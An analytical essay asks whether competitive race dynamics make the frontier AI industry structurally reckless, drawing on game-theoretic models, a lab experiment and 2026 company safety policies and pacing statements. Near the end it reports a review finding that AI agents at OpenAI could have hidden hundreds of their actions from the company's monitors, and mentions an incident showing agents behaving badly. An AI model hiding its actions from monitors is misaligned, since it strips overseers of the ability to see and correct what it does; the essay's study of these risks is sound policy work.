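# Race dynamics as a structural vice of the AI industry

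## The question and the terms it uses

Race dynamics in artificial intelligence are the pressures on competing developers to put speed before safety because each fears falling behind the others. Companies under this pressure often say that the technology they build could do enormous harm, that it would be better to build it more slowly, and that no company can slow down alone, yet they keep building it. The question is whether this pattern makes the AI industry as a whole reckless, and whether it could do so even if every company can defend its own conduct.

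In 2026 the companies and their staff described the puzzle unusually plainly. That summer more than 1,200 employees of the leading companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support work on tools for deliberately slowing AI progress. They wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration", as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. On 12 September leading figures at Anthropic, SpaceXAI, OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed a slower pace within a nine-hour period, as Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026).

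In November Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. But its research continued during the delay, and Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that the delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, perhaps slightly more.

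### The companies and what they compete for

A frontier AI company trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Only a handful of firms can pay for the data and hardware this requires (Grey and Segerie, *The AI Risk Spectrum*, 2025). The American ones include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Chinese developers include DeepSeek and Zhipu. Leads are short enough that a company can lose one through a single cautious decision. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, in a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026).

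AI companies compete most obviously for customers and investors' money, which Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, treats as what drives the whole contest. He notes that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public and talks of a potential market of $30 trillion. The companies also compete for researchers, and governments see a national stake in the outcome. Grey and Segerie compare the contest to what economists call "winner-take-all", where most of the gain goes to whoever first reaches the key capabilities. If that comparison is right, a month's delay could cost a company far more than a month's sales.

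### Recklessness and negligence

People inside the industry already use the word "reckless". Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that not building AI has downsides, but building it too fast is reckless. In ordinary speech the word may mean little more than "hasty", but criminal law defines it more precisely. Under the *Model Penal Code*, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a template for US state legislatures, a person acts recklessly when he or she "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk". The person must know about the risk and go ahead anyway, and doing so must be a gross departure from what a law-abiding person would do in the same situation.

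Most of the difficulty lies in the word "unjustifiable". The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206*, which explains a state law modelled on the code, gives the example of a surgeon who performs an operation that will probably kill the patient. The surgeon may still not be reckless if the patient has no safer chance. Whether a risk is justifiable therefore depends on its purpose and the alternatives as well as its size. If a slower, safer operation was available and the surgeon chose the fast one to get ahead of a colleague, the same risk would be unjustifiable.

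Negligence involves the same kind of risk, but the actor fails to notice a danger that a reasonable person would have noticed. A driver who has never had the brakes checked and does not know they are failing is negligent, but the same driver would be reckless to set off after feeling the pedal go soft.

If frontier AI companies are at fault here, the fault is more likely recklessness than negligence, because they can hardly claim not to have noticed the risk. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). One employee's estimate does not necessarily show what his company knows, but Amodei has also published warnings about losing control of AI systems.

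In everyday terms, being reckless means knowingly taking a substantial risk without adequate justification. The code's legal test compares the actor with a law-abiding person "in the actor's situation", and a frontier company can say that its situation includes rivals who will not wait. The industry as a whole cannot say this, because those rivals are its own members, though American companies taken together can still say it about China.

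### Vice, and what might have one

People apply the words "virtue" and "vice" both to lasting traits and to single acts or desires, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2020) explains, and Aristotle took the lasting trait to be primary. On his view a vice, the opposite of a virtue, is a settled disposition that people acquire by habit, so one reckless act does not amount to a vice. Courage has two opposites, cowardice and rashness. Rashness is the closest to recklessness on his list, although his rash man is too confident in the face of danger to himself, while the dangers of AI fall largely on people outside the companies.

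Aristotle also separates the vicious person from the weak-willed one, whom he calls akratic. Drawing on him, the philosopher Julia Annas (2023) contrasts a vicious person, who does something cruel without inner conflict or regret, with an akratic person, who does the same thing but recognises it as a lapse and regrets it. *Becoming Bad*, an essay on Aristotle's account, adds that the bad person's reason endorses the wrong action, with the help of rationalisation and denial, and that this makes the badness stable.

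Whether regret counts against vice is less clear than this suggests. Müller (2015) points out in *Aristotle on Vice* that Aristotle seems to hold two views of the vicious person. In one, vicious people are as principled as virtuous people but have the wrong values. In Book IX of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, however, Aristotle describes bad people as in conflict with themselves and full of regret. So even on Aristotle's account, the unease that AI executives express in public would not by itself clear them of vice.

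All of this concerns human beings, but a vice could be defined more broadly as a stable bad trait, shown in how its bearer reliably acts, chooses or responds to reasons. This definition leaves open what sort of thing can have a vice, and there are three candidates here.

An agent has aims and beliefs and acts on them; a person is the ordinary example. A group agent is a group organised enough to form its own aims and judgements and act on them. A company with a board, a chief executive and a budget is usually one. Anthropic made a decision when it put off its training run, and anyone may ask it for its reasons. The *Model Penal Code* allows for this by using "person" to cover corporations and unincorporated associations where relevant.

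A system here is a set of agents whose actions affect one another. Its structure is the rules, incentives, resources and expectations that limit and steer what anyone in a given position can do. A system need not be able to make decisions as a whole. The AI industry, for example, has no board or chief executive. It resembles rush-hour traffic, where drivers choosing their own routes produce a jam that none of them chose.

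The AI industry is currently a system, but it would begin to look like a group agent if the frontier companies created a joint body with the power to set the pace for all of them. In the United States they would need help to do this. Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support, and an article in Lawfare argues that uncertainty about antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, already discourages the companies from working together on safety.

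### The argument

A structural vice is a vice that one ascribes to a system of interacting agents which is not itself an agent. The case for finding one in the AI industry has four premises:

1. Each frontier AI company's conduct is defensible, given what the others are doing.
2. Together, the companies knowingly impose a serious risk that nothing adequate justifies.
3. Competition reproduces this pattern even when the people and the companies change.
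4. A system that stably behaves like this has the vice of recklessness.

It follows that the industry is reckless, even if no company in it is.

Premises 1 and 2 are consistent: each company's conduct can be defensible while the industry's as a whole is not, because the two judgments rest on different comparisons. A company defending itself compares continuing with stopping alone while everyone else continues. Fortune (2026) attributes to experts the view that stopping alone risks giving ground to less cautious rivals. Judging all the companies together means comparing all of them continuing with all of them slowing down, so the excuse about rivals no longer applies, except to rivals abroad. This is why Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, a standard example from game theory in which each player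 does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if both had cooperated.

"Defensible" in premise 1 has to mean morally defensible, not just profitable. Continuing may well be a company's best reply, the choice that serves it best given what the others are doing, but wrongful conduct can also be a best reply. Amodei offers a moral defence in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argues that by building carefully and showing rivals that it can be done, Anthropic can make the total risk lower than it would be if the company did not exist. He calls this a race to the top. He also admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field, so even on his account the defence depends on which effect is larger.

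The claim that nothing adequate justifies the joint risk is also open to dispute, because there are serious justifications. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. That is a strong reason to build AI, and some reason to build it quickly, since people will die waiting. How much danger it justifies is a separate question. Competition with China is a more direct argument for speed. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in September 2026 that "we can't pause" because the Chinese won't. Amodei draws a narrower conclusion from the same worry, that the democracies can slow down by about as much as their lead, but no more. If he is right, competition with China justifies only some of the haste, and the rest needs another justification.

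The claim about reproduction is what would make the danger a lasting trait of the industry. If the danger came from a few impatient executives, it would leave when they did, and there would be little reason to call it a vice of the industry. In one episode that fits the claim, Anthropic refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and the US Defense Department cut its use of them. Hours later OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, as Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* recounts. OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's concerns, and one substitution is thin evidence for a general law, but it is what one would expect if a company that holds back merely leaves room for another.

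Premise 4 is the philosophical one. It has a loose precedent in the work of the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who argued that many people mostly following accepted rules can produce an injustice with no single wrongdoer. Speaking of vice goes further, because the word describes character.

The conclusion uses the words "even if", so the argument does not rule out individual blame. If premise 1 is false, the industry might still be reckless, but the finding would be much less interesting because ordinary blame would already cover much of it.

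### Two rival verdicts

Many critics think the companies deserve ordinary blame. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026 over its race with OpenAI, wrote that "Neither company is acting responsibly". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down* quotes a former Microsoft executive's reply to the companies' request for a way to slow down: "They could just stop." On this view, premise 1 is false because the pressure, though real, is a temptation, and giving in to temptation is an ordinary kind of fault.

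Max Tegmark, the founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, makes a more damaging criticism. He told Axios that the companies spent years stalling regulation, and said, "It's their fault that we have the race condition in the first place." If he is right, a company cannot defend itself by treating its rivals' behaviour as given, because it helped cause that behaviour.

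Two colleagues can agree on how dangerous AI is and still disagree about whether their employer is to blame for the danger. Hubinger publicly backed Coxon's warning and added that there is not yet a plan for aligning AI far more capable than people, but he also wrote that he believes Anthropic is trying its best.

On the other rival verdict, the outcome is bad, and perhaps no company is to blame for it, but "vice" is the wrong word. On Aristotle's account, a vice involves reason that endorses the wrong thing, or at least a person who could regret it. An industry has executives who endorse and regret things, but no reason or regret of its own. Calling it reckless would then be like calling a traffic jam inconsiderate, which is an understandable complaint but doesn't imply that the jam has a character. Grey and Segerie use a plainer term, classing race dynamics as a "risk amplifier", something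 that makes every other danger from AI more likely and more severe. Regulators can already use that label to decide where to look, so anyone who wants to keep the word "vice" has to explain what it adds.

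## How competition raises risk when every company makes its best choice

Companies can make a technology more dangerous even if each of them sees the danger clearly and responds sensibly to what the others do. Suppose, using illustrative figures, that two companies are racing to build a powerful AI system, and each can go Careful or Fast. If no disaster follows, the winner gets 100 and the loser gets 20. Companies that go at the same speed each win half the time, but a Fast company beats a Careful one 80% of the time. A Careful winner's system causes a disaster 5% of the time and a Fast winner's 20% of the time, and after a disaster both companies get nothing.

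If both companies go Careful, they have a 95% chance of avoiding a disaster. Each can then expect 60, the average of 100 for winning and 20 for losing, so the expected payoff is 57 each. If both go Fast, the chance of avoiding a disaster falls to 80% and the expected payoff to 48 each. If only one goes Fast, it has a 64% chance of winning without a disaster and a 19% chance of losing without one, so its expected payoff is 67.8, while its Careful rival's is 31.8.

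| | Rival goes Careful | Rival goes Fast |
|---|---|---|
| Company goes Careful | expects 57; disaster risk 5% | expects 31.8; disaster risk 17% |
| Company goes Fast | expects 67.8; disaster risk 17% | expects 48; disaster risk 20% |

Fast is the best reply in both columns, so both companies go Fast. Each ends up with 48 instead of the 57 it would get if both went Careful, and the risk of disaster is 20% instead of 5%. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and neither company can escape it alone. A company that switched to Careful on its own would lose 16.2 and lower the risk only to 17%, because its Fast rival would usually win.

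### When the companies also pay for a disaster

So far, a disaster only wipes out what the companies would have earned from the race. Suppose each company also loses an amount, D, which might stand for its existing business or the lives of the people who run it. Every figure in the table then falls by D times the risk of disaster.

Against a Careful rival, a company that goes Fast gains 10.8 but raises the risk by 12 percentage points, from 5% to 17%. Careful is the better choice once 12% of D exceeds 10.8, which happens when D is above 90. Against a Fast rival, a company that goes Careful gives up 16.2 and lowers the risk by only 3 percentage points, so Careful is the better choice only when D is above 540.

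Below 90, Fast is always the best reply, and above 540, Careful always is. Between 90 and 540, each company's best reply is to do whatever the other does. In that range, it is stable for both to choose Careful or for both to choose Fast, because neither company gains by changing course alone. Both would prefer to be Careful together. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt, after a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only if they work together, and who will each settle for a rabbit if they expect the other to.

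The same three ranges appear in Fudenberg and Koh's much richer model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), where two firms can change speed at any moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety. When the danger is low, the firms race and cannot sustain a safe pace. When it is moderate, racing and keeping a safe pace are both stable. When it is high, keeping a safe pace is stable but all-out racing is not.

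In that model, the lower cutoff is (1 − g)(α − β) and the upper cutoff is (1 − g)α, where g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed, α is how fast a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β is how fast its rival's progress lowers them. The lower cutoff depends on what the firms gain by advancing together, and the upper one on what a firm gains by advancing alone. Between the cutoffs, firms may race even though they would rather slow down together. The width of this range is (1 − g)β, so it grows as a rival's progress does more harm to a firm's profits.

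*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a philosophy teacher's post on the forum LessWrong, considers a choice between building superintelligent AI and not building it at all. The race stops being a prisoner's dilemma when the expected gain from building alone falls to zero. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, that happens at a 10% chance of disaster, and if it is 99 times as bad, at 1%. Several heads of AI companies have put the chance at 10% or more or refused to call it negligible, so the post argues that, given their own views of the risk, an agreement to hold off should be feasible.

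*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the much bleaker conclusion that a worse disaster does not deter the race and even widens the range of conditions in which rational actors race at an expected loss. The two-company example can reproduce this. Suppose a company can drop out and collect the loser's 20, while its rival goes Fast regardless. Dropping out is worth 16 − 0.2D and racing is worth 48 − 0.2D. The 0.2D is the same in both cases, so racing is better by 32 however terrible the disaster is.

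The disagreement is over whether one company's restraint lowers the total risk. In the original example, going Careful against a Fast rival lowers it by three points, because the Careful company sometimes wins, and a large enough D justifies that choice. If the rival alone would create the same danger, no value of D justifies going Careful. A company that says its own restraint would change nothing is therefore making a factual claim, and the case for racing depends heavily on whether that claim is true.

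### Assurance and punishment

In the prisoner's dilemma range, trust doesn't help, because a company certain that its rival would go Careful would still gain by going Fast. The company would choose Careful only if someone made Fast less attractive. With D at zero, that would take a penalty on Fast of more than 10.8 if the rival goes Careful, or more than 16.2 if the rival goes Fast.

When D is between 90 and 540, a company already wants to go Careful if its rival will, without any threat of punishment. But it lacks a reason to believe that the rival will. The higher D is, the less sure it needs to be. At 100, a company has to be about 92% sure of its rival before Careful is the better choice. At 200 it has to be 44% sure, and at 300 only 22%. So a fairly weak assurance could be enough for companies that expect a disaster to hurt them badly, while those whose D is just above 90 would need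 something close to proof.

The difference between an assurance game and a prisoner's dilemma also affects how to read what executives say. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he replied. Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange. A company that says it would slow down if its rivals did is describing an assurance game. If it is really in a prisoner's dilemma, its statement is a poor guide to what it would do, because it would have a strong incentive to speed up once the others slowed.

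In the model in *Racing to Ruin*, when risk is high relative to the profits from going further, each firm wants to stop if and only if the other does. Whether both stop depends on how soon each can see that the other has stopped, and on how much each trusts its rival to be rational rather than the kind of firm that never stops. With little trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, the firms may stop immediately or race to the end. With a lot of trust, the chance that two rational firms race forever becomes very small. At moderate levels of trust, quick detection can make stopping immediately unstable, because each firm loses little by waiting for the other to stop first. Stopping immediately becomes stable again only when detection is even faster.

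Secrecy causes a different problem. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms whose progress stays hidden until they release a product. A firm that breaks an understanding to go slowly can then build a lead before its rival finds out. When the danger is moderate and there is a limit on how high it can rise, the understanding survives only if the rival would find out soon enough. On discovering the breach, the rival starts racing. This is a kind of punishment, but it needs no court or regulator because the rival would want to race by then anyway.

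In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reject the usual case for racing, which treats the contest as a prisoner's dilemma. Writing mainly about countries, they accept that racing may be warranted if the opponent is certain to race, but they argue that such certainty is implausible and that one's own conduct affects whether the opponent races. This matters in an assurance game, because a company that speeds up as a precaution gives its rival a reason to do the same.

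### Losses that fall on outsiders

D includes only what a company itself loses, or what the people deciding for it count as a loss. Suppose a disaster would cost the rest of the world 10,000 and the companies nothing beyond their earnings. When both go Fast, the rest of the world's expected loss rises from 500 to 2,000, while the companies' combined earnings fall only from 114 to 96. The extra 1,500 is not in the table and does not change either company's best reply, because the people who would bear it do not make the choice.

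Fudenberg and Koh make the same assumption openly. In their model, a disaster affects companies only by ending their profits, and they note that restraint would be easier to sustain if companies took any of society's losses into account. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, adds that a company whose haste puts several companies' futures at risk weighs only the risk to its own. Gan's benchmark is the coordinated pace that would be best for the companies jointly, which still leaves out outsiders' losses. Even companies that cooperated perfectly might therefore go faster than people outside the industry would accept.

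Human extinction is a partial exception because the executives would die too, which could make their D very large. But even an executive who fears dying in the disaster may consider only a few of the eight billion lives that would be lost.

### Capability, safety and enmity

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an early formal model of an AI race, lets developers choose any level of caution instead of just two. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. A team's score is c − s, so more caution lowers the score. The team with the highest score builds the first AI, which works with probability s, the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

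A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if another team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e stands for enmity. At e = 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Enmity need not involve hatred. In the two-company example, where the winner gets 100 and the loser gets 20, e would be 0.8.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. All of them choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that shaves a tiny amount ε off its safety raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth s × e to it, so it gains εse/μ. But it would have won anyway one time in n, and in those cases the extra danger costs it ε/n. Teams keep cutting safety until the gain and the cost are equal, which gives

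s = μ/(en),

or full safety if that comes to more than 1.

With μ at 2 and e at 1, two teams take full precautions, while four teams each choose a safety level of one half, which leaves a 50% chance of disaster. If enmity then falls by half, all four take full precautions. The technology itself also matters, because when μ is small, teams differ little in skill and one can overtake almost any other by taking risks.

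More information usually raises the risk of disaster. For two teams, again with μ at 2 and e at 1, the risk is zero if neither knows anything about capabilities, one in three if each knows only its own, and about 42% if each knows both. A team that learns it is weak doesn't expect to win often, so it has little to lose by taking less care. When every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the strongest always wins. Its safety level is Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team, so it takes very little care in a close race. Where skill matters little and enmity is low, however, full information can be safer than each team knowing only its own capability.

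This is compatible with the finding that secrecy makes restraint harder, because the two papers consider different kinds of information. Teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose once, and they learn how advanced they are relative to each other. Firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* can respond to each other, and they learn whether a rival is still keeping to a safe pace. An inspector who confirmed that companies were keeping to a limit, without publishing how advanced each one's models were, might provide the benefit of the second kind of information with less of the harm from the first.

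### The number of companies

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, adding teams usually increases the danger, except when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety while racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at a wide range of mental tasks. Speed raises a firm's chance of arriving first, while safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but slows the firm down. In the model, when more firms share the same total resources, more of that total goes into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

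They also find a critical market size above which firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained why in a 2026 article from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy. A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well race and hope to win. In the two-company example, each company likewise expects to lose by racing once D is above 240, but both choosing Fast remains stable until D reaches 540.

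In the Chicago model, giving each firm more resources always speeds up AGI, but the effect on risk depends on how many firms are competing. With few enough firms, the extra resources can go into safety as well as speed, and the risk can fall. Restricting companies' computing power could therefore increase the risk in a concentrated industry, even if it reduced the risk in a crowded one.

Gan estimates what a shared limit might achieve. In his main case, three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe during that time. Under a shared limit on the computing power used for research, the same progress takes 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1%. The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions taken from a published scenario, so these figures are not a forecast, but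 they show how far the racing pace could be from the pace the companies would jointly prefer.

The models differ on how much one company's caution slows its rivals. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn find that if a firm can credibly commit to going slower, its competitors should slow down too. Gan finds that competitors slow down only partly, and that their response depends on how the prize works. In the two-company example with D below 90, the rival does not slow down at all. Whether leading by example can work, as in Anthropic's "race to the top", depends on which of these models is closest to the truth.

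### A race between paid volunteers

All of this assumes that people choose their best replies. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in such a race. They analysed the choices of 338 of the participants they recruited through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies. Each participant played a company competing with one other, and in every round both chose Safe or Unsafe development.

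Choosing Safe moved a player forward one step, and choosing Unsafe moved them one and a half. Each player earned 1 unit for the round if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. When they differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2. But the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything from the race. The chance of this grew with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

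The researchers' main preregistered predictions failed. People facing a maximum risk of 90% chose Unsafe as often as people facing 60%, about 56% of the time from the second round on. In a group the researchers added later, with a maximum risk of 10%, the figure was 64%. A separate test of each person's appetite for risk did not predict their choices either. Of the simple strategies the researchers modelled, the stable one at a maximum risk of 90% was to start Safe and then copy the opponent. Two players using that strategy would have stayed Safe throughout, but the real players took much more risk.

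The opponent's last move did predict Unsafe choices. In one analysis, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were more than twice as high if the opponent had just done so. This fits an assurance game, where each side's caution depends on the other's, but the researchers found the pattern only after their planned tests had failed.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about a third higher for each step they were behind. That result was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the analysis excluded first-round choices. In a simpler analysis that estimated one overall effect for race position, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. So falling behind may push people towards risk in some situations, but the experiment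 doesn't show that it does so in general.

The study can show even less about real companies. Each pair played for a few pounds over about nine rounds, with no boards, customers or regulators. Only a winner could suffer the setback, so no player could cause a disaster that also harmed the other player or anyone else. Before counting the prize and the setback, two players who both chose Unsafe also earned more per round than two who both chose Safe. Since every player had a rival, the study cannot show how much risk people would have taken without one.

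### When the models fail

The trap in the two-company example depends on the assumption that caution only lowers a company's payoff, which may be false if customers pay more for a system they can trust. Suppose D is zero and a Careful winner earns a premium on top of the 100. A premium of about 23 is enough that, when both companies are Careful, neither gains by switching. At about 86, Careful becomes each company's best choice whatever the other does. Businesses that buy AI have reasons to pay for reliability, but the safety that customers notice, such as a chatbot that doesn't insult them, may have little to do with the safety that prevents a catastrophe.

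Liability can make the companies bear outsiders' losses. If every company has to pay towards the damage whoever causes it, the payment adds to D, and in the example each company's share has to pass 540 before Careful is always best. Billing only the company that caused the disaster works much better, because a company can then reduce its own bill by being careful even when its rival is not. Once that bill passes 80, both companies choosing Careful is stable, and once it passes 180, Careful is always best. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* also names private liability as a remedy, along with sharing the prize, which reduces the reward for deploying first. But a company cannot pay more than it owns, and after the worst disasters there might be no court left to make it pay.

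In Gan's model, the contest also disappears if companies publish every advance immediately. None can then get ahead by going faster, so they slow to the pace they would choose if they coordinated. He notes that real releases come late and incomplete, and that foreign rivals can read them too.

Slowing down may also fail to make anyone safer. Gan separates the danger of taking each new step in capability from the danger that builds up each month a powerful system is in use. Delay helps if it gives safety research time to reduce both. If nearly all the danger comes from systems already in use, and safety research can't reduce it quickly enough, going slower only prolongs the exposure. In that case, the industry's haste would not be the problem it is in the other models.

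A company with a big enough lead does better by being careful. Suppose a leader facing a Fast rival would win 98% of the time by going Fast and 90% of the time by going Careful. With D at zero, Careful is worth 87.1 to the leader and Fast is worth 78.7, because the added risk of disaster from going Fast outweighs the slightly better chance of winning. But if leads are as short as Amodei says, few companies will be in that position.

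## How competition has shaped what AI companies do about safety

A company with a long lead risks less by being careful, and Anthropic's safety rules include a version of this idea. Under version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which it published on 24 February 2026, how long the company will hold back a dangerous model depends partly on how far ahead it is, a more complicated commitment than its much simpler original promise from 2023.

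### Safety rules that depend on rivals

The first version of the policy sorted AI models into levels of danger and listed the safeguards each level required. If Anthropic's models were about to reach a level before its safeguards were ready, the company would pause training until they were, whatever its commercial rivals did. The only exception was an extreme emergency. Anthropic's example was a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

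In October 2024 Anthropic added a footnote that set a much lower bar for relaxing its safeguards. It might do so if another developer reached, or was about to reach, a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards, because the risk Anthropic added would then be small. Anthropic would also have to acknowledge how large the overall risk was and press the US government to regulate. The footnote rests on the factual claim that one company's restraint barely changes the total danger, which was also central to the two-company example.

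OpenAI put a similar exception into its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, which sets out the capabilities it considers dangerous and what it will do about them. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind had already written in the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* that its adoption of some protections might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

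OpenAI's last condition is supposed to prevent a race to the bottom, but it only partly does so. If caution were scored from 0 to 10, with OpenAI at 8 and a careless newcomer at 3, OpenAI could not drop to 3, but it could drop to 4 if its other conditions were met. Another company with the same clause could then do the same. The least careful developer would therefore have lowered the minimum for the others, even if none of them became as careless as it was.

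Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Under an appendix on competitors, Anthropic will "delay AI development and deployment as needed" if it has a significant lead and the danger of catastrophe is serious (quoted in *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm*, a LessWrong post). The delay lasts until the company has a "strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained" or has used up its lead. The appendix does not oblige Anthropic to stop if it has no lead to begin with.

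Anthropic's stated reason is that if one developer paused while others carried on with weaker protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that stopping would not help anyone if competitors were racing ahead. The company also gave reasons other than competition: testing for dangerous capabilities had produced less clear answers than it had hoped, governments had been slow to act, and a single company might be unable to meet the strictest security requirements.

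The LessWrong post describes a hypothetical case in which Anthropic has a two-month lead when its safety researchers find that their main arguments for a model's safety no longer hold. The policy requires a delay, the researchers are influential enough to get one, and the company starts losing perhaps $2 billion in value a day. The author expects the company to try the cheapest fixes first. Even if it didn't, the policy would require a delay of at most two months, however long the fixes took. Anthropic must also estimate its lead without seeing its rivals' unreleased models, and a low estimate would shorten the delay.

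In terms of the two-company example, Anthropic promised in 2023 to choose Careful whatever its rival did. Its later rules make that choice depend on its rivals or on its lead, as one would expect if the company had come to doubt that restraint on its own was worthwhile. But a company that simply found its old promise inconvenient might write the same rules, because competition is a more respectable reason to give than convenience. The documents are therefore good evidence of which reasons the companies want to be able to give, but weaker evidence of what motivated the people who wrote them.

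### The calls to slow down

In June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI still disagreed publicly about who should control the pace of AI development. Anthropic wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing it. OpenAI had argued a day earlier that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately set the rules, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

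OpenAI's position softened over the summer. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society had time to adapt, according to Axios. In early September its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that companies might need to slow down as AI took over more of the research and became harder to monitor (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research*). When Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, OpenAI was therefore already partly receptive to the idea.

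Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed, neither of them about competition. AI had begun to accelerate its own development (recursive self-improvement), and a serious security incident at OpenAI had shown how badly AI agents could behave. He also wrote that calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones.

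Amodei's account complicates the claim that rivals forced every company to hurry. If he saw little point in slowing down in 2023, that alone could explain why Anthropic didn't. By his account, the danger and the value of extra time changed in 2026. That fits the models in which companies become more willing to hold back as a disaster becomes more likely or more harmful to them, although he gave this account afterwards.

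Amodei's plan had three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed on its own only to the first step. The evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Amodei left limits on the rate of progress to joint action by companies and governments.

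Altman called the evaluators a "great idea" and promised the same at OpenAI. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports that he accepted that a greater focus on safety would have drawbacks, but thought it worthwhile to maintain confidence that American companies were developing AI responsibly. Musk also agreed that development needed to slow down, but ABC News reported no specific commitment from him.

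Thus the only promise that Anthropic and OpenAI both made would not slow anything down by itself. It could still help in an assurance game, because evaluators inside every company could give each one confidence that the others were holding back. But evaluators can only check a company against limits it has accepted, and in September the companies had no common limit on pace.

The evaluators may also find dangers that a company has missed. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR, an AI evaluation nonprofit, and Redwood Research, a safety research group, found that AI agents at OpenAI could have hidden hundreds of their actions from the company's monitors. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified this.

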